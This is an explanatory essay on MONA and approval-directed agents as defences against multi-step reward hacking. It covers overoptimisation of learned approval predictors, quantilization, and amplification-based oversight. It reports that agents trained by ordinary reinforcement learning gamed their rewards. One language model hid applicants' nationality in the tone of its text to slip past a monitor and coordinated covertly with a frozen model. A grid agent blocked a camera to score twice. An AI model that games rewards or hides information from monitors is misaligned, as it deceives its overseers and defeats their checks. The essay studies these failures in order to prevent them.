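$$a_{\text{MONA}} \;=\; \arg\max_a \;\big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

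Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's forecasts instead of from actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues say Christiano's approval-directed agents have a similar aim.

MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce an early step because it makes a later one possible. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for example by making that action look more useful than it is.

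They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both methods the same rewards within each.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its code earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward during training but wrote better code.

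In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model performed just as well after the swap, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

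The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural-network agents from the original project's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

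The researchers designed these settings to make multi-step hacking possible and easy to see. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers instructed the coding model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The results show that the method can work, but not how often such hacks would arise in ordinary office work.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacks. In the coding task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The office assistant could write a misleading explanation that earns immediate approval. In his AXRP interview, Lindner agreed that the work is mostly about outer alignment, which concerns whether training rewards the right behaviour. An agent might still pursue a reward hack for reasons that its training rewards didn't create.

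### How much performance does foresight cost?

In the coding and loan tasks, MONA's lower measured reward wasn't much of a loss, because the extra reward came from behaviour the researchers didn't want. The loss matters when the measured outcome is right and the overseer's forecast is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it from their approval.

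Go has a perfectly specified reward, so designers have no reason to give up such moves, but most office work has no such reward. When an agent's strategy makes no sense to the overseer but earns a high reward, the strategy may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't always tell which. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting reward hacks is probably enough.

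Designers can also compromise by letting the agent plan a limited number of steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, agents that planned further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When random errors were added to the approval reward, larger errors meant the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well, but even with large errors there was a planning horizon at which it did well without cheating. A learned predictor's errors are harder to deal with than random noise because the same mistake can affect every similar action.

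### When approval depends on what happens next

Designers might try to improve the overseer's forecasts by letting a second model finish the task and using the result as approval, much like the completion-based labels used in mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, with a frozen model making the decision after each rewritten application. The agent being trained couldn't coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to do so with the frozen model by conveying the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model used this information without being told to.

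They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. This rules out several ways of producing step labels automatically, including the one in *Math-Shepherd*. They also rank six ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. They base the ranking on argument and leave testing it in realistic settings to others.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness |
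|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if she finished the task herself | Rules out plans she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Misses benefits she can't foresee |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task herself in a simulator | The agent can nudge her into completing a hack |
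| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and uses the final reward | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

A predictor that first estimates outcomes and then estimates the overseer's rating of them is closest to the third row. Its outcome model may have learned that "while this offer is open" raises the signature rate, without any record of why. The predicted rating will then be high even though nobody has approved of misleading clients. If the outcome model also simulates the assistant's later actions, the method is closer to the fifth row.

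Christiano's 2014 proposal lets the overseer use hindsight, which can help her catch mistakes she would otherwise miss. For example, a client's complaint can reveal that a deadline was false. But if training rewards the actions that look best in hindsight, the agent can again gain from influencing what she will see.

Repeated training can still select for actions that get results, even if the agent never plans beyond its next action. Suppose designers treat every signed contract as approved. Each month they retrain the assistant to use the phrase as often as it appeared in the previous month's successful emails. If the phrase raises the signing rate from 50% to 70%, its odds of appearing in an email grow by a factor of $0.70/0.50 = 1.4$ a month. Starting from 1% of emails, it reaches 36% after a year and 97% after two.

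### Replacing exact approval with a learned predictor

In the main Camera Dropbox experiments, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. A real overseer can't supply this approval for every action, so Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on the agent's time, situation and action. One predicted the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating. The approval reward was the first probability minus the second.

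The best run with a learned, calibrated predictor used 512 training examples. The agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so it may have had too little training. An agent that usually fails at the task also has few chances to cheat.

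Most of Heath's results also come from a single run in one small environment, so they don't show whether learned approval is safe. Longer training might bring the agent up to the original standard or bring the cheating back. Heath says either result would be informative.

The design also has a limitation for an overseer with few labels, because one of its two classifiers has to learn to recognise cheating. This is easy in a grid where a program can detect a blocked camera. But MONA is attractive mainly because nobody needs to recognise the hack, and designers lose much of that advantage if they need examples of each hack to train the approval predictor.

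### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

Suppose the assistant compares 100 equally good actions, and the approval predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented example). The action with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error. For 100 draws, the largest is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error of the top-scored action}\big] \;\approx\; 0.2 \times 2.51 \;\approx\; 0.50$$

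The predictor is right on average, but it overrates the chosen action by half a point. The expected overestimate is 0.31 with ten candidates and 0.77 with 10,000. If the errors come from having few labels, halving the errors typically takes four times as many labels. An overseer who can label only a few hundred actions therefore can't easily offset the added error when an agent can compare thousands.

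Choosing the top score still helps when some actions really are better. Suppose real quality has a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.2^2} \;=\; 20\%$$

With 100 candidates, the top-scoring candidate scores 0.56 above average but is actually 0.11 better than average. More candidates would improve the choice a little, as long as the errors keep the same distribution.

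Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, such as an email that reliably gets signatures by misleading clients. Its real quality is 1 below the average of the other actions, but the predictor scores it higher than any ordinary action. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring option will then choose a harmful action whenever it finds one.

| Candidates compared | Chance that at least one is harmful | Average real quality of the choice, relative to an ordinary action |
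|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | +0.06 |
| 100 | 9.5% | +0.01 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.58 |

More searching improves the choice at first, then makes it much worse, while the predicted score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in learned reward models in 2022. According to Heath's summary, optimising harder against a learned reward first raised performance on a trusted reward, then lowered it.

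MONA's short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the harmful email needs only one step. Asking the overseer to rate the chosen action again removes the selection error from its estimate, since her new rating had no influence on the choice. But she can do this for only a small share of decisions. Updating the predictor as labels arrive, as Asghari and colleagues did with their reward model, means each new rating also improves predictions for similar actions.

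Another remedy is to optimize less aggressively. Jessica Taylor's quantilization (2015) picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the top one. If the fraction is 10%, no action is more than ten times as likely as under a random choice among all actions. With 100 candidates in the example above, the chance of a harmful choice falls from 9.5% to about 1%, and average real quality rises from +0.01 to about +0.07.

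Quantilization's benefit depends on harmful actions being rare among the proposals. If half of the assistant's draft emails mislead clients, every draft in the best-scoring tenth could be misleading, and a random choice from that tenth would then mislead clients every time. Quantilization also gives up some performance when the predictor is accurate, a loss similar to MONA's.

### The person and the learned substitute

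In his 2026 post, Byrnes explains why approval-direction looks attractive despite these problems. An agent that maximises its overseer's future evaluation has a reason to deceive her, because successful deception would earn a good rating. If the agent instead judges plans by her present views, a plan to deceive her scores badly because she disapproves of it now.

Byrnes compares this to someone who takes pride in honesty because a person they admire values it. They would like that person's praise but wouldn't fake honesty to get it, because they can imagine what the person would think of the pretence. Byrnes takes this as evidence that approval-direction is compatible with general intelligence, though he has no plan for building it into a machine.

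He then gives two objections, which he credits to the alignment researcher Abram Demski. One is that the agent must use a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute may differ from the person. An honest man may be wrong about what his hero values, and he can't find out if he relies only on his imagination. An approval predictor has the same problem unless the overseer keeps supplying labels, and selecting the highest-scoring plans makes the predictor's errors matter more.

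The other objection is that the substitute's judgement is limited by the person's knowledge. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing advanced nanotechnology. While planning, it might consider an approach that involves physics no human has heard of. A person could test the finished device, but a copy of her judgement inside the agent has to rate the unfinished idea and has no basis for doing so. If it rejects every idea she wouldn't understand, the agent can't invent the technology.

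The agent could try to get around this second objection by using outcome data to learn which unfamiliar ideas tend to lead to working devices, then giving those ideas high scores. This is Christiano's "stuff like X" reasoning again, in a field where the overseer is least able to notice that a successful device has a hidden fault.

### Giving the overseer assistants

Christiano responds by proposing to make the overseer more capable as the agent improves. In the 2014 post, also on Arbital, he suggests that an approval-directed agent could advise its overseer, help her define a better overseer, or itself oversee a more powerful successor. He expects this to turn out well if the early overseers approve of the changes and can recognise real improvements. He also expects many mistakes to be mild. An overseer who rates actions carelessly should get a careless agent rather than one that works against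 her.

His later research developed this into iterated distillation and amplification:

1. The overseer works with several copies of the current agent, which help her judge difficult actions. This is the amplification step.
2. Designers train a new agent to do what the assisted overseer would do or approve of. This is the distillation step.
3. Copies of the new agent become her assistants, and the process repeats.

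For the contract emails, one assistant could examine why the phrase works, another could read clients' replies, and a third could check whether the price was about to change. Together they might show the manager that clients believed in a deadline that didn't exist. She could then reject the phrase because she understood its effect, regardless of the signature rate.

Christiano wants the assisted overseer to know everything relevant that the agent knows. Dai questioned whether she could. Training gives the agent patterns from a huge number of past cases, while the overseer starts each evaluation without them. Christiano acknowledged that even if she had access to the same data, she might not find the same patterns. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't fully solve this, because she may need help seeing why an action is bad, and the agent has no incentive to point it out.

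A second agent could argue against the proposal, as the challenger does in Christiano's earlier procedure. But Christiano says it is still an open question whether such debates work.

Dai also worried about flaws in the evaluation itself. Training keeps whatever earns high ratings, so it could produce an answer that confuses the overseer or exploits a bug in her tools, even if the agent never intended to deceive anyone. Designers could inspect the agent throughout training and go back to an earlier version when they find a problem. This works only if harmful changes develop slowly enough to catch and the overseer recognises them. Dai doubted that future training methods would always change agents so gradually.

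Byrnes is more pessimistic. He doesn't think these training methods would work well enough to produce very powerful AI, so in his view they don't answer either of his objections.

Using many assistants helps less if they all learned from the same logs. Suppose each of three assistants has a 30% chance of missing the false deadline. All three miss it 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they share one mistaken belief about why clients sign. When all three miss it, the manager approves the email with more confidence than she would have had alone.
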